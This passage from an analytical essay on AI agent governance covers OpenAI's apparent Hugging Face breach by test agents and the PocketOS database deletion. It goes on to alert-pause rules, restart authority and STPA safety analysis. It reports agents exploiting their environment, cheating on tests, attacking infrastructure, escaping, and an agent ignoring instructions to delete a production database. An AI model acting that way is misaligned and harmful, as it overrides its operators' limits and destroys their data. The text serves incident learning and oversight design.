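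Under the new 30-minute rule, a test with a severe alert stops unless someone shows that it can safely continue. This is an improvement on 27 June, when the test apparently continued because nobody had shown that it should stop. But the rule might not have changed that decision. OpenAI describes it for alerts from the software that reads models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a different tool. The responders had also found an explanation for the activity, and a tired engineer could easily treat a known cause as proof of a false alarm. A company that copies the rule should therefore call an alert false only if the activity didn't happen or someone had authorised it.

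A rough calculation shows when such a pause is worthwhile. If p is the chance that the alert is real, L the harm that a pause would prevent and C the cost of pausing, the company should pause when

p × L > C

The invoice agent enters 40 invoices an hour, so pausing it for half an hour delays 20 of them. If that delay costs €100 in staff time and a payment to a false account costs €10,000, pausing is worthwhile when more than 1% of such alerts are real. This calculation leaves out the effect of 99 false alarms on the person who receives them, which is much the same as the effect of constant approval requests. A company that wants people to respond quickly also has to reduce false alarms.

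The rights to stop and restart an agent should probably belong to different people. Many people can have the power to stop an invoice agent, because stopping it by mistake does little harm, but restarting it requires someone who knows what has gone wrong before. The decision of 7 July looks worse than that of 27 June because by 7 July responders had found that the store was under unauthorised administrator control. Whoever approves a restart should first have to read every earlier report about the same agents, which at OpenAI would have included the sighting in May. The invoice agent's register already lists who can stop it, and could have one more row for the person who may restart it.

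Security specialists give similar advice in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). They want companies to decide in advance when odd behaviour by an agent becomes an incident, isolate the agent at that point, and investigate before restoring its access. They also recommend comparing an agent's activity across sessions, because some actions look suspicious only when seen together.

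### Rogue agents and root causes

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that a common public explanation of the incident, that the agents "went rogue", treats their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions it set. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar argument to the officials investigating the incident, including a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. It warns that an inquiry into the model's behaviour alone may end up building the company's defence for it.

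Studying the model is still useful. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wants independent root-cause investigations of misbehaving agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that these could include removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Such work could show why the agents tried to cheat on their test. OpenAI's own investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But even a full explanation of the agents' behaviour would not show why people who saw the activity let it continue.

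Investigators use blame-free analysis because people speak more openly when they don't expect punishment. But a company can misuse it to conclude that "the system" failed and nobody is accountable. *AUDITA* proposes keeping one certified record that supports both an inquiry for learning and a separate account, for insurers and regulators, of who contributed how much. This seems sensible for logs but would work less well for interviews, because staff who expect their words to reach a regulator will choose them carefully.

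### How far these cases can be trusted

Outsiders have judged OpenAI harshly. The commentary *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace* calls the decision to let the models continue after the outage "utterly insane", and one of the specialists quoted by IANS calls the lack of extra monitoring "nothing short of negligence". Anyone who knows about the break-in will see each signal as pointing to it. But the staff saw those signals among other alerts, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar ones came to nothing. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary says they "should have".

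The lack of hindsight probably excuses the advice of 27 June more than it excuses the restart. By 7 July, people could have seen that the same tests, with powerful agents and reduced safeguards, needed closer monitoring than before, even without foreseeing a break-in at another company.

The organisational history also comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, a second research group, carried out an outside review, but Wijk and colleagues explain that their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from 7–13 July. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or remedies, and hadn't seen its report before publication. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), three researchers had six days for the work. OpenAI also left out the instructions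 it gave the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The evidence on PocketOS is a little better in one respect, because two companies with opposing interests agree on most of the facts.

OpenAI's test also differed from ordinary office work. The agents had a hacking task, unusually large amounts of computing time and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software of its ordinary product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An invoice agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. But many companies have the same organisational weaknesses,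 such as shared credentials, teams that don't read each other's reports, and on-call staff without a clear rule for stopping things.

Neither case shows how often agents fail. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists a 30-hour outage under *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The monitor collects incidents and hazards, so it doesn't count companies whose agents work on their databases without trouble. Without that count, nobody can calculate a failure rate.

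The missing count also makes causes harder to identify. Suppose nine out of ten companies whose agents caused serious damage had given them overly broad tokens. If nine out of ten companies without any damage had done the same, broad tokens wouldn't help predict which companies will have an accident. PocketOS is still a good reason to narrow a token, since the agent couldn't have deleted the volume if its token hadn't allowed it. A company can at least keep its own count by recording how many tasks its agents complete, along with every failure and near miss.

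### Using STPA before anything goes wrong

Several recent papers apply STPA to AI systems before an accident happens. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends her colleagues an email that reveals what the appointment is for, even though nobody attacked the agent and each of its tools worked.

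Doshi and colleagues begin by listing everyone the agent affects, including colleagues who never use it. They ask what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Her colleagues value timely news, so another is a late notice. From these losses they derive rules that software can check, and sort them into four groups:

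| Type of rule | Calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Always block | Sending private details to someone who isn't attending the event |
| Always require | One email to each participant after every change |
| Allow without asking | The first such email to each participant |
| Ask the user | Including private information in an email |

Separate software has to enforce the rules, because the agent might ignore them, as the one at PocketOS ignored its instructions. The user has to answer a prompt only when a loss is possible. Doshi and colleagues checked the design in a mathematical model. Without the rules, the checking program quickly found ways for private data to leak, and with them it found none within the limits of its search. The researchers had not yet built the software for a real agent, and the method depends on correct labels for what is private. They expect it to work better for agents with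 one narrow job, since nobody can write precise rules for an agent that might do anything.

The effort STPA takes may put companies off, but they can start with the losses that matter most. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Google estimated that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who had used the method made the estimate after the fact. About a year before OpenAI's incident, Mylius's worked example of an AI company whose agent might not be trustworthy listed a delayed shutdown among the unsafe actions.

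STPA has gaps where agents work in groups. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI system. They note that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. But their prompts cover a simple arrangement with one controller, and they leave the harder case of several agents, which OpenAI's incident involved, to later work.

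Companies will probably ask language models to do some of the analysis, and will then have to rely on those models too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and counts the on-call engineer, the model and the software that checks the model's output among the controllers. The hazards it finds include unlogged requests to the model and reports emailed while errors remain unresolved.

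A company's existing register of agents is a good starting point for drawing a control structure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used registers of algorithms to draw control structures covering both the technology and the organisations around it. For the supplier payment, the register and the trust map would supply most of the parties, and the analyst would add who can give orders to each party and what feedback they get in return. The weakest feedback would probably be from the real supplier, whose complaint may arrive a month after a false payment. If the company sent a message to the supplier's old contact address whenever its bank details changed, it might hear about a false change the same day.
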